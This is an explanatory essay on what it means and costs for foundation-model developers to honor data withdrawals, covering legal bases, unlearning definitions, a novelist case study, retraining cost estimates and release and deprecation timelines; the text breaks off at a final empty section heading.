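# The cost of honoring data withdrawal across a foundation model's lifecycle

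## What withdrawing data from a trained model can mean

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on a broad collection of text, images or other material, and that the developer and others then adapt to many tasks. The training material comes from web pages, books, software code, licensed archives and users' conversations, and much of it belongs to or describes people who had no part in the training. A withdrawal is a demand or legal event after which a developer may no longer use certain data it has already collected. For example, a person may ask a company to erase her data, a publisher may let a licence lapse, or a court may rule that a developer had no right to a set of files.

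When someone withdraws data from an ordinary database, staff delete the entries and wait for the backups to expire. Withdrawing data from a trained model is harder because the developer has already used it to set the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and deleting the files doesn't change the weights. Developers can respond in several ways, which differ greatly in cost and in what they leave behind, but people tend to describe them all with the same few words ("delete", "forget", "unlearn"). *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on large language models (LLMs), reports little consensus on how to put a right to be forgotten into practice for these models.

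### From collection to retirement

A developer might obtain the text of a novel under a licence or collect it from a website with a crawler (a program that downloads web pages in bulk). Either way, there are immediately several copies: the raw download, a cleaned version, a version split into tokens (the short strings of characters that a language model processes), the backups, and any copies the developer has passed on to partners who share the dataset.

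Pretraining comes next. The training program starts with random weights and adjusts them as it runs through the corpus, so that the model gets better at predicting each next token. The result is a base model, from which the developer and others make further models. In post-training, the developer trains the base model on smaller sets of example conversations and graded answers. The novel may enter the training data a second time here, for example as the source of questions about its plot.

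Once the model is deployed, text can also reach users from sources other than its weights. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists search indexes, caches and the long-term memory of AI agents among the places where information can survive after a developer has changed the model. A user who pastes in a chapter may leave a copy in any of them. Other companies also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data, and the resulting models still carry the novel's influence. The last stage is retirement, when the developer ends access to a version, with or without deleting its weights.

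The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, uses a coarser division. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) puts everything up to and including training into a "development phase" and everything after it into a "deployment phase". The finer stages matter for withdrawals because the same request means deleting a file before pretraining, dealing with weights after it, and trying to get other people's copies deleted or replaced after a release. Guidance from the French data protection authority (CNIL), *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), covers that last stage. It advises developers who retrain a model to supply users with the new version, by contract if necessary, and to encourage anyone holding an older one to delete or replace it.

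### Why the weights hold no row to delete

At each training step the program takes a batch of text x, measures the model's prediction error on it, and moves the weights a short way in the direction that reduces the error:

w_new = w − η∇ℓ(x; w)

Here w is the set of all the weights, ℓ is the error, ∇ℓ is its slope with respect to the weights, and η is a small step size. Training on one page of the novel slightly changes a great many weights, and each of those weights is also changed by millions of other pages.

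Even if the developer had recorded the exact weight update from that page, subtracting it at the end of training would not produce the model that would have resulted from training without the page. Every later update was computed from weights that the page had already changed, so those updates would have been different too. In general, the only sure way to find out what they would have been is to rerun those training steps.

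The EDPB describes models as usually containing no records that can be isolated, only parameters that represent probabilistic relationships in the data. Liu (2024) writes in *Machine Unlearning in 2024* that data would ideally count as borrowed, so that its owner could have it returned, but training turns it into something closer to a consumable.

CNIL points out that some simpler kinds of model, such as support vector machines, do store certain training examples explicitly. A chatbot that looks up answers in a separate knowledge base also has rows there that its operator can delete. Even without such rows, a large model can memorize passages, storing them in its weights closely enough that someone could extract them nearly word for word. Whether the weights then legally count as a copy, or as personal data, is contested.

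### Who can withdraw, and on what basis

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), is the best-known legal basis for withdrawing data. Article 17 obliges an organisation to erase a person's data without undue delay on any of six grounds, including unlawful processing, an objection where the organisation has no overriding interest, and withdrawn consent where no other legal ground applies. Exceptions include freedom of expression and research that erasure would seriously impair. In a February 2026 report on enforcement, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) called the right to erasure one of the most frequently exercised in the GDPR. Article 7(3) lets people withdraw consent at any time, but what an organisation did under that consent before the withdrawal stays lawful. A developer that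 trained with valid consent therefore trained lawfully, and the dispute is over what it keeps and continues to use.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) cautions that it is still debatable whether Article 17 applies to the model as well as the dataset, although machine-learning researchers often assume it does. CNIL says it does if the model is not anonymous, but lets a developer refuse when compliance would cost too much in proportion to the harm. In one of its examples, a public figure asks for erasure from a language model built on public sources, and the developer may in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. In another, a man discovers that an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of his claim, and the developer must in principle offer a solution.

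California's right is narrower, covering only personal information that a business has collected from the consumer who requests deletion, according to the statute as reproduced in Greenberg Traurig's *California Consumer Privacy Act*. It doesn't cover data the business got from a third party, which plausibly excludes most of a scraped corpus. In August 2026 the state legislature voted to close this gap and sent the bill, SB 923, to the governor, according to the state privacy agency's announcement, *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights* (CalPrivacy, 2026). *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, by Francis, Do and Gray, describes an earlier amendment that extended "personal information" to AI systems capable of outputting it.

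Copyright owners have other ways to withdraw their work. The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone to copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis of large bodies of material, unless the owner has expressly reserved that use. For online works, the reservation should be machine-readable. It applies to future copying, so a publisher who adds one after the crawl has no obvious claim on a finished model. If the work was licensed, the contract determines whether the developer must delete only the files when the licence ends or also do something about the models it trained on them.

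Finally, a court or regulator can order a withdrawal that nobody requested. After finding an infringement, European privacy regulators may order a developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset. If that is impossible, the EDPB's opinion allows them to order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the measure is proportionate. Lawyers call the erasure of a model "algorithmic disgorgement" or, often in copyright disputes, "model destruction."

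### Five ways to honor a withdrawal

A developer can respond to a withdrawal in five ways, alone or in combination. They are ranked here by how much of the withdrawn data's effect remains in the deployed model, from most to least.

Prospective exclusion means deleting the stored data and leaving it out of future training. Models already trained on the data do not change.

Output suppression leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses filters or refusals to keep the data from users. CNIL accepts filters as a fallback where retraining would be disproportionate, if the developer can show that people cannot get around them. In a loosely similar case in 2019, the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results from users in the member states without necessarily deleting the underlying information. However, Bogen and colleagues note that an operator may have to retain the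 information it wants to block so that the filter can recognise it.

Approximate unlearning edits the weights so that the model behaves roughly as if the developer had left the data out. How much of the data's influence remains depends on the method, and it is very uncertain whether such edits work. Training a model to refuse questions on a topic falls somewhere between approximate unlearning and suppression, because it changes the weights but produces refusals that a model that had never seen the data would not give.

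Exact unlearning produces a model that provably could have come from training without the withdrawn data, so nothing in its weights depends on that data. The simplest method is to retrain from scratch, but few developers of large models would pay to do that for one request.

Retiring a model version removes the most. If the developer also deletes the weights, its servers no longer hold what the version learned from the withdrawn data or from any other data. Copies that others downloaded remain, as do derived models.

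The order holds only for the model in use. A developer could retire a model and then train its successor on the same files, so a serious response at any level also needs to exclude those files from future training.

### The retraining standard

Researchers have a formal test for whether a model is free of some data. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), sets it out in full. Let D be the training data, F the forget set (the exact training records that the withdrawal covers), and R = D∖F the data that remains. Let Train(S) be the training procedure applied to a dataset S, and Θ_S the model it produces.

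Training involves chance, for example in the order in which the program presents the text, so two runs on identical data give two different models. The test therefore compares distributions, meaning the whole range of models that a procedure could produce and how likely each one is. An unlearning procedure takes the trained model Θ_D and the forget set F and returns a new model Θ′. It is exact if, for every D and every F,

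L(Θ′) = L(Θ_R)

where L(·) denotes the distribution. It is approximate if the two distributions lie within some tolerance τ of each other, Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ, under a stated measure of distance.

A common choice of distance borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much one record can affect a result. For every set S of possible outcomes it requires

Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] + δ

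and the same with the two models exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the factor e^ε is about 1.105. If 2% of the models retrained without the novel would complete a certain sentence from it, then at most about 2.2% of the unlearned models may do so.

The 2% is acceptable under this definition because the model only has to match the retrained model, which may also complete the sentence by luck or from other sources. A handful of prompts cannot establish that a model meets the definition, because the requirement covers the full distribution. Even the weights may not be enough to prove it. Liu gives the example of a straight line fitted to points that already lie exactly on it. Removing a point leaves the line unchanged, so nobody could tell from the line whether the point had been there. Proof has to come from a record of how the developer trained the model.

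### The argument over the word "unlearning"

Most generative AI methods called "machine unlearning" do not aim to meet this standard. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term for those that do and rename the rest. These other methods include lowering the probability of chosen outputs, scrambling a model's internal activity on a topic until its answers become useless, overwriting one fact with another, training the model to reply "I don't know", and filtering.

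Their case rests largely on how researchers measure success. Many treat data as removed when the model fails to reproduce a reference answer, for instance when ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, drops toward zero. But a model retrained without the data would often still give partly correct answers. Driving the score to zero can therefore make a model behave less like the retrained one, and a blanket refusal scores very well. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, compares the edited model with a retrained one, but several later papers that used TOFU left out that comparison. Another benchmark, WMDP, tests models on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. It has no defined set of training records to remove, so it measures the suppression of a capability.

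In the paper's clearest example, a developer trains a model without permission on worked mathematical solutions that another company's model generated, and must later withdraw them. After an edit, the model might refuse every problem in that collection and still be more skilled at mathematics than if it had never trained on the solutions. The retraining standard requires removing that gain too, unless a model retrained without the solutions would also have it.

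Yoon and colleagues consider the objection that a person with private data at stake may care only that nobody can extract it. They agree that non-disclosure is often enough, and ask only that people call it non-disclosure. To the objection that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model just for comparison, they answer that an aim remains distinct even when it can't be achieved. They propose substitutes, such as a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the forget set or a retraining study at smaller scale. These substitutes are less satisfying, because memorization varies from model to model, so a small model can mislead about a large one, and a useful checkpoint may not exist for data from early in pretraining.

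Bogen and colleagues keep the broad sense of "unlearning" but insist on the same distinction between removing data's influence and suppressing outputs. The disagreement is therefore about vocabulary, but it matters to the person who made the request. If a company tells her that it has "unlearned" her data, she cannot tell whether it retrained a model or added a filter. CNIL recommends that developers state whether they interpreted a request as concerning the training data or the model, and how they responded.

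### A novelist withdraws her book

Suppose the author withdraws the novel. The developer's corpus holds the file her publisher supplied, two pirated copies from file-sharing sites, several hundred reviews, a study guide, and essays that quote the best lines. The formal standard assumes F has already been chosen, but most of the difficulty here is deciding which of these documents belong in F.

If F is only the publisher's file, the developer can retrain without it and satisfy the standard perfectly, but the new model may still recite whole chapters because the pirated copies stayed in D∖F. If F covers every copy of the text, someone has to find them all, including scans full of errors. The retrained model should then lose the long verbatim passages, but it could still give the plot, the characters' names and often-quoted lines. Preventing that would also require removing reviews and essays,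 which other people wrote and the novelist has no right to withdraw. Liu makes a similar point about the *New York Times*, which could ask a developer to unlearn its articles but could never list every quotation and reworking of them. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes the same distinction between the Harry Potter books, which can form a forget set, and Harry Potter as a concept, which is spread throughout a model.

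Leaving protected works out of the training data does not guarantee that their content stays out. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so its corpus contains no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. Bogen and colleagues show that it still produces a recognisable Mickey when a user types the name, because people's own licensed photographs, from Disney World for example, include him. This one example does not show how often this happens.

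For the novelist, the five responses come out as follows.

| Response | The publisher's file | The file's effect on the current model | What pirated copies, reviews and quotations contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospective exclusion | Deleted | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Output suppression | Possibly kept, so that the filter can recognise the text | Unchanged, but hidden where the filter works | Hidden where the wording matches |
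| Approximate unlearning | Often needed for the edit, then deleted | Reduced by an uncertain amount | May shrink too, unpredictably |
| Exact unlearning, F = the file | Deleted | None | Remains |
| Retirement with deletion of weights | May still sit in storage | None, once the version is gone | Gone with the version, but back in any successor trained on the same corpus |

Yoon and colleagues accept the result in the fourth row. They argue that if the same information also appears in D∖F, a retrained model and a correctly unlearned one should both be able to answer from "authorized data". That seems right for the reviews, but it fails for the pirated copies, which nobody authorized. Whether a withdrawal covers one file or every copy of a work depends on the statute, contract or order behind it and cannot be settled mathematically.

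Even without duplicates, removing a record may not stop a model from producing its content. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model might generate a particular phone number after its developer has removed every trace of that number from the training data, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Exact unlearning can also remove abilities the author never objected to. If the novel was the corpus's only source for an invented dialect, the model loses its ability to write in that dialect. An author who mainly wants to stop a chatbot from reciting her chapters may be better served by a good filter, which can block the text whichever copy it came from, than by exact retraining with too narrow a forget set.

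## The cost of retraining without the withdrawn data

People usually dismiss retraining from scratch as too expensive. *A.I.'s un-learning problem* (Pastis, 2023) describes how James Zou, a Stanford professor, had already trained a model on health and genetic records from the UK Biobank when the Biobank wrote that some participants had withdrawn. Removing their data would have meant retraining the model from scratch and losing the money and effort already put into it. The article also cites OpenAI's chief executive, who reportedly said training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million.

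CNIL accepts disproportionate cost as a reason to refuse an erasure request. Whether retraining is disproportionately costly depends on the size of the model, the developer's budget and the number of requests that one retraining can settle.

### The price of one run

Training a language model takes roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the program works out the correction. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, N counts only those. The cost is then

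cost = C ÷ (peak chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

Training a model with 400 billion weights on 42 trillion tokens of text takes about 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 9.9×10^14 operations per second. At 40% utilization it achieves about 4×10^14, so the run takes 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million. A cluster of 50,000 chips would finish in 58 days.

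A 100,000-word novel has perhaps 130,000 tokens, so its proportional share of the $140 million training bill is about 43 cents. Removing it by full retraining would cost the full amount, the same as removing a million novels together.

Both the rental price of H100s and their utilization are uncertain. One-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 and the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median on-demand list price of $3.92 for November. Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) assumes 15% to 35% utilization for pretraining. The table gives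 the resulting cost of 10^26 operations on H100s, in millions of dollars.

| Utilization | Chip-hours | At $1.70 (contract, Oct 2025) | At $2.35 (contract, Mar 2026) | At $2.74 (completed rentals, Oct 2026) | At $3.92 (on-demand list price, Nov 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 69 million | 118 | 163 | 190 | 272 |
| 35% | 80 million | 136 | 189 | 220 | 315 |
| 25% | 112 million | 191 | 264 | 308 | 440 |
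| 15% | 187 million | 318 | 440 | 513 | 734 |

The highest figure is about six times the lowest. Large developers probably belong near the top of the table, because they can afford engineers to tune a long run. Denain and Wu chose low utilization partly because they were studying Chinese companies, which they assumed used the H800. That chip has the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections. A reasonable central figure for late 2026 is $190 million.

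Newer chips lower the cost only slightly. Nvidia's B200 has a peak speed about 2.3 times the H100's, so at 40% utilization the same run takes 31 million chip-hours. At the on-demand price Sarı lists for the B200, $7.99 an hour, the run costs about $247 million, compared with $272 million on H100s at their list price. Using 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic helps more. Denain and Wu assume that it raises peak speed by about half, which would cut the cost by a third if utilization stayed the same.

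### Estimates for real models

In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training runs of 45 frontier models (those among the ten largest by training compute when released) from hardware depreciation and energy use, and found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year. The underlying paper, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), also tried cloud rental prices, which gave costs about twice as high on average. It expected the rental method to overestimate because large developers own their chips or rent them under private agreements. For the same reason, the figures in the table may be too high for such companies.

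A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, based on Epoch's database with data up to July 2026, shows that the cost of the most expensive known training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. Poleg warns that the estimates are substantially uncertain. They imply that GPT-4 cost tens of millions, well below the $100 million its maker reportedly gave, perhaps because that figure included more than hardware and energy.

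Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use for training, but Anthropic recently did so in part. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), stated that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that this limit includes post-training and quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the models "used considerably less". For most of these models, $190 million is therefore closer to a maximum than an average.

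The word "most" does not rule out larger models. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov considers 3×10^26 operations for Anthropic's larger Fable 5.0 and guesses 1.5×10^27 for a run planned for 2027. At the same rates, those runs would cost about $570 million and $2.9 billion. Nesov is guessing from outside Anthropic, and had just halved an earlier estimate for one series of Claude models because of Anthropic's disclosure.

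### What a developer has to repeat

The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a model. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of its released models accounted for 9.6% of that. They found shares of 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed their spending. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas, and unreleased models.

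A developer that retrains already knows which ideas worked, so it can skip most of the exploratory experiments. A company's entire research computing budget therefore overstates the cost of retraining four- to tenfold. The developer also has the rest of the corpus, already collected and cleaned. These savings depend on having kept the old code, settings and data lists, which the developer needs to repeat the run. If it also saved intermediate versions of the model or kept its data sources apart, it may need to repeat only part of the run.

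Withdrawing data can also affect synthetic data. Suppose an earlier model, trained on the novel, wrote some of the practice problems used to train the current one. Those problems may carry traces of the novel, so a strict developer would have to regenerate them with a model that wasn't trained on it.

Post-training has to be repeated because it starts from the base model's weights, which retraining changes. It can be expensive relative to the number of operations involved. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time generating answers for a grader to score, and chips run far below peak speed during generation. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5% to 20% for this stage in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. If a tenth of the 10^26 operations were reinforcement learning at 5% utilization, that tenth would take 56 million chip-hours, nearly as many as the other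 nine tenths. The whole run would cost about $325 million instead of $190 million.

The developer also has to repeat its safety tests, because no two training runs give the same model and earlier results don't carry over. Customers have to repeat their own checks too, such as a bank that tested its prompts and software against the old version, or a hospital that had that version approved for a particular use. There is little public evidence on what this costs. If 5,000 business customers each spent $10,000 on it, the total would be $50 million, most of which would not appear in the developer's accounts.

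### Scarce chips and delayed releases

The real cost of using a chip is what it could have earned elsewhere. A developer renting chips at $1.70 an hour each pays $118 million for the run, but if it could sublet them at $2.74, the run's real cost is $190 million. SemiAnalysis heard of renters dividing their clusters and subletting the parts.

When chips are hard to find at any price, the market rate understates the cost of retraining. In early 2026, half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 H100s or the similar H200s had none left, and buyers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. A developer that retrains during such a shortage has to take chips from serving customers or training its next model. If each chip would otherwise bring in $6 an hour from customers (a hypothetical figure), the 69 million chip-hours would cost about $417 million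 in lost sales.

A delayed release could cost more than that. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in about a quarter, more than $5 billion a month. If retraining an old model had delayed that growth by one month, Anthropic would have lost about $440 million in revenue for each month the growth lasted. This is an upper estimate because it assumes all the growth depended on the delayed work and Anthropic could not have rented other chips.

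Sources disagree about how scarce chips are at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a May estimate that demand for model output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Spot rents for the B200 were 28% higher in November than in May, according to Silicon Data figures in the Chinese outlet 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in recent weeks. The Silicon Data figures also show rents on 24-month contracts rising by only 14%, which may mean that buyers expect the shortage to ease. If it does, retraining will cost developers much less in lost sales.

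### Rebuilding an old model later

Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less computation each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates the improvement at about sixfold a year. At constant chip prices, a model that costs $190 million to train today could be matched for about $32 million in a year and $5 million in two. Rising chip rental prices offset some of this saving. H100 prices rose by about 60% between the $1.70 contracts of October 2025 and the $2.74 rentals a year later, although the two figures measure different parts of the market. Another such rise would make next year's bill $51 million, just over a quarter of today's.

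Algorithmic improvements may save small developers less on retraining than large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a design that uses only part of the model for each token makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25.

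A model rebuilt with a newer method also falls outside the formal retraining standard, which assumes an unchanged training procedure. This hardly matters to the novelist, since the new weights don't depend on her book unless the developer took a shortcut. One cheap way to catch up is to train on the output of an existing model, and if that model had learned from the novel, some of the novel's influence could return.

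Cheaper retraining most helps those who only need to match an older model's quality, such as a company whose product works well enough with last year's model. A frontier laboratory competes on its newest model, so when someone withdraws data from that model, the laboratory has to pay today's price for retraining or wait for it to fall.

### Who could afford it

The same formula gives very different costs for different developers. The table shows three illustrative runs on H100s at 40% utilization and $2.74 an hour.

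| Developer | Run | Operations | Chip-hours | Chip cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory | 400 billion weights, 42 trillion tokens | 10^26 | 69 million | $190 million |
| Small open-model developer | 8 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2×10^23 | 500,000 | $1.4 million |
| Company that only fine-tunes | 70 billion weights, 100 million tokens | 4.2×10^19 | 29 | $80 |

A frontier laboratory can afford a single retraining. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). At that rate, $190 million is less than two days' spending. It is also under 1% of the annualized revenue that SemiAnalysis reported in the spring. Even with expensive post-training and several separate base models to redo, an annual retraining would probably take a few percent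 of the computing budget.

If Anthropic retrained separately for every erasure request, about 210 requests a year would use up its entire computing budget, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could receive that many in a day. But one run can serve every request that arrives before it starts, so the cost per request depends mostly on how long people have to wait.

Retraining is therefore too expensive to do on demand, but the richest developers can afford to do it occasionally. A regulator that weighs the $190 million cost against the harm to one person will usually find it disproportionate, however rich the company is. The same cost is easier to justify if 100,000 people or a whole publishing house withdraw at once. A developer deciding whether to comply would also compare the cost with the likely fine.

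Retraining would cost smaller developers far less, but they also have less money to cover it. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing over a year, and Denain and Wu's figure for the share spent on final training runs implies that those runs cost about $32 million for all its released models. Repeating them would take more than a fifth of that budget, about twice the proportion for OpenAI. China's six leading AI companies also have less revenue, together earning about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

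A university group or start-up that trains an 8-billion-weight model might be unable to raise $1.4 million a second time, especially if a grant paid for the first run. A shortage of chips also affects these developers more, since the run would take 326 days on 64 chips. If they have published the model's weights, as open-model developers do, retraining does not change the copies already downloaded.

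For a company that only fine-tunes, the cost depends on where the withdrawn data is. If it is in the company's own fine-tuning set, retraining costs about as much as a restaurant meal, and checking the new model costs far more than training it. Some companies avoid retraining. Xayn, a German company that Pastis describes, trained a separate small model for each user on a shared base model, so it could delete a user's model on request.

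If the withdrawn data is in the base model, the company depends on that model's developer to retrain it, because the company usually has neither the original corpus nor the money to train on it. Once the developer provides a model retrained without the data, the company can repeat its own fine-tuning for about $80 in chip time, but it has to test its product again.

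## Waiting for the next model version

A developer that will not pay for a special retraining can wait for one it has already planned. Large developers train new base models anyway, to use newer data and better methods. The team preparing the next corpus can add the novel to a list of blocked sources, and the training run costs practically the same without it. The developer still has to find the copies, but it can search for thousands of withdrawn works in one pass.

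Leaving data out is this easy only before the training run starts. Suppose the training program goes through the corpus once, in random order, and someone withdraws a page when the run is half finished. The program has an even chance of not having reached the page yet, in which case it can skip it. Otherwise the developer has to go back to a version of the model saved before the page came up and repeat the training from there. The size of the withdrawal also matters, because a model might get worse without a large publisher's archive, while the loss of one novel would not be noticeable.

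### The case for prospective exclusion

Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft, defends this practice in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*. The article appeared on the website of the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Kota says privacy teams already work this way, and that they keep the person's data out of fine-tuning jobs and feedback loops as well as new training runs.

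Kota argues that a company can guarantee and audit exclusion today, whereas unlearning is still too unreliable and hard to verify. Retraining would also do little for the person's privacy, because one person's influence is spread thinly over billions of weights. The argument holds only if the training was lawful, the request comes from a single person, and tests already show that the model is not memorizing or leaking the data. Kota writes that "a planned refresh is back on the table" if any of these conditions fails.

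The testing condition matters most. A phone number that appears once in a corpus has almost no influence on the average weight, but the model may have memorized it, so showing that its influence is spread thinly proves little without the tests. The developer runs those tests and decides what counts as a leak. The other two conditions exclude many of the withdrawals that developers care about most, since a publisher is not a single person and copyright owners often dispute that the training was lawful. Kota's remedy is a planned refresh, so even a person whose data leaks may have to wait.

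Exclusion is also hard to guarantee. A crawler may later find the withdrawn page at another address. As with an output filter, the developer has to keep something that identifies the text, such as a short code computed from it. A code for the exact file won't match a scan of a book with one wrong letter, while looser matching will also block reviews that quote the book. An auditor can confirm that the listed files are absent from the new corpus, but confirming that no other copy got in is much harder.

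Kota admits that no enforcement case has tested the position and warns that it fails unless the privacy, legal, engineering and product teams all agree on it.

### How long the wait lasts

Developers freeze the corpus some time before a release, and a request that arrives after the freeze has to wait for the next one. Let T be the number of months between freezes, L the months from a freeze to the release of the resulting model, and S the months for which the old version stays in service after that. If requests arrive evenly over time, the average request waits T/2 for the next freeze, so

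average wait for a clean model = T/2 + L

average wait until the old model is gone = T/2 + L + S

where a clean model is one trained without the withdrawn data. With six months between freezes, four from freeze to release and twelve more months of service for the old version, the averages are 3 + 4 = 7 months and 3 + 4 + 12 = 19 months. Someone who writes the day before a freeze waits four months and sixteen. Someone who writes the day after waits ten and twenty-two.

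Most of these people will also see the developer release another model trained on their data after they have asked it to stop. If the developer freezes its corpus at the start of January, it releases the model at the start of May, and requests made in between come too late for that model. Those four months are two thirds of the six-month cycle, so two thirds of requests arrive during them.

The GDPR gives an organisation one month to tell a person what it has done about a request, and up to two more if requests are complex or numerous. This deadline applies to the reply, so a developer can meet it even though, on the assumptions above, a model trained without the person's data would take more than three months to arrive. The developer can delete the stored files within days, filter the current model's output until the next model is ready, and write back within the month to say when that will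 be. These steps may not satisfy the separate duty to erase data "without undue delay". If a regulator decides that the weights themselves contain the person's data, a nineteen-month wait will be hard to defend.

### New releases on an old base model

The seven-month figure applies only if every new version starts from random weights, and many don't. A developer can make a new version by improving the post-training of last year's base model, or by continuing to pretrain that model on new text. Leaving the novel out of the new text doesn't remove its influence, because training resumes from weights that the novel helped to set. That influence may fade, but nobody can tell by how much without testing.

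DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, is a well-documented example. It released V3 in December 2024 after pretraining it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its reasoning model R1, released a month later, used the same base model, as did an update to V3 in March 2025. For V3.1, released in August, DeepSeek continued pretraining the old base model on another 840 billion tokens, and in December it released V3.2, which was built from V3.1. Someone who withdrew a page in January 2025 would have seen a year of new releases but no model trained without that page. Continuing from the old model was cheaper than starting over, since 840 billion tokens is less than 6% of the original run.

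American developers disclose less. SemiAnalysis wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI had not completed and broadly deployed a full-scale pretraining run for a new frontier model since GPT-4o, eighteen months earlier. GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI offered for a few months in 2025, is a partial exception. By contrast, Google stated that same month in its documentation for Gemini 3 Pro that the model was not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one.

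Outsiders sometimes use knowledge cutoffs, the dates after which models have little information about the world, to guess whether two models share a base model, but matching cutoffs don't prove that they do. OpenAI gives September 2024 as the cutoff for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which suggests a common base. Google gives January 2025 for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, even though they have different bases. A person waiting for a model trained without their data therefore needs the developer to state which base model a release uses and when it finalized that base model's training data.

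GPT-5 came out in August 2025, more than ten months after its cutoff. Four months from freeze to release may therefore be optimistic, although a cutoff is not exactly a freeze. The table shows how the wait, in months, changes with these assumptions.

| Case | Between freezes for new base models | Freeze to release | Old version's extra service | Average wait for a clean model | Average wait until the old model is gone | Longest wait until the old model is gone |
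|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 6 | 4 | 12 | 7 | 19 | 22 |
| Slower release | 6 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 25 | 28 |
| Rarer base models | 18 | 4 | 12 | 13 | 25 | 34 |
| Both | 18 | 10 | 12 | 19 | 31 | 40 |
| Old version retired at once | 6 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 10 |

For some leading developers, the evidence from 2025 makes a gap of eighteen months between new base models at least as plausible as a gap of six. If these developers exclude withdrawn data only from future training, their users could easily wait a year or more for a model trained without it.

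### Why old versions stay in service

Keeping an old version available costs money even if few people use it. The frontier model in the earlier cost example has 400 billion weights, which take up 400 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes and also needs room for the conversations it is processing, so one copy occupies a server with eight chips. At $2.74 per chip-hour, that server costs about $192,000 a year. A developer that keeps fifty such servers ready around the world for a declining model pays almost $10 million a year. Each answer also costs more, because an unpopular model receives too few requests for the chips to process many at once.

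Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number. Customers want older models kept, because businesses have to repeat their checks when a version disappears and some private users become attached to a model's manner. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying subscribers within days after many of them complained. It finally withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

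Developers publish deprecation schedules, which tell customers when a version will stop working. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, announced its deprecation in June 2025 and retired it in January 2026, more than seven months after launching Claude Opus 4. OpenAI, by contrast, removed the expensive GPT-4.5 from its developer interface less than five months after release.

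Twelve months of further service is therefore a business choice that a developer could change. If it gave customers only two months after each clean release, the average wait until the old model was gone would fall from nineteen months to nine. Much of the burden of that change would fall on customers, who would have to repeat their tests sooner.

### Keeping the weights of retired models

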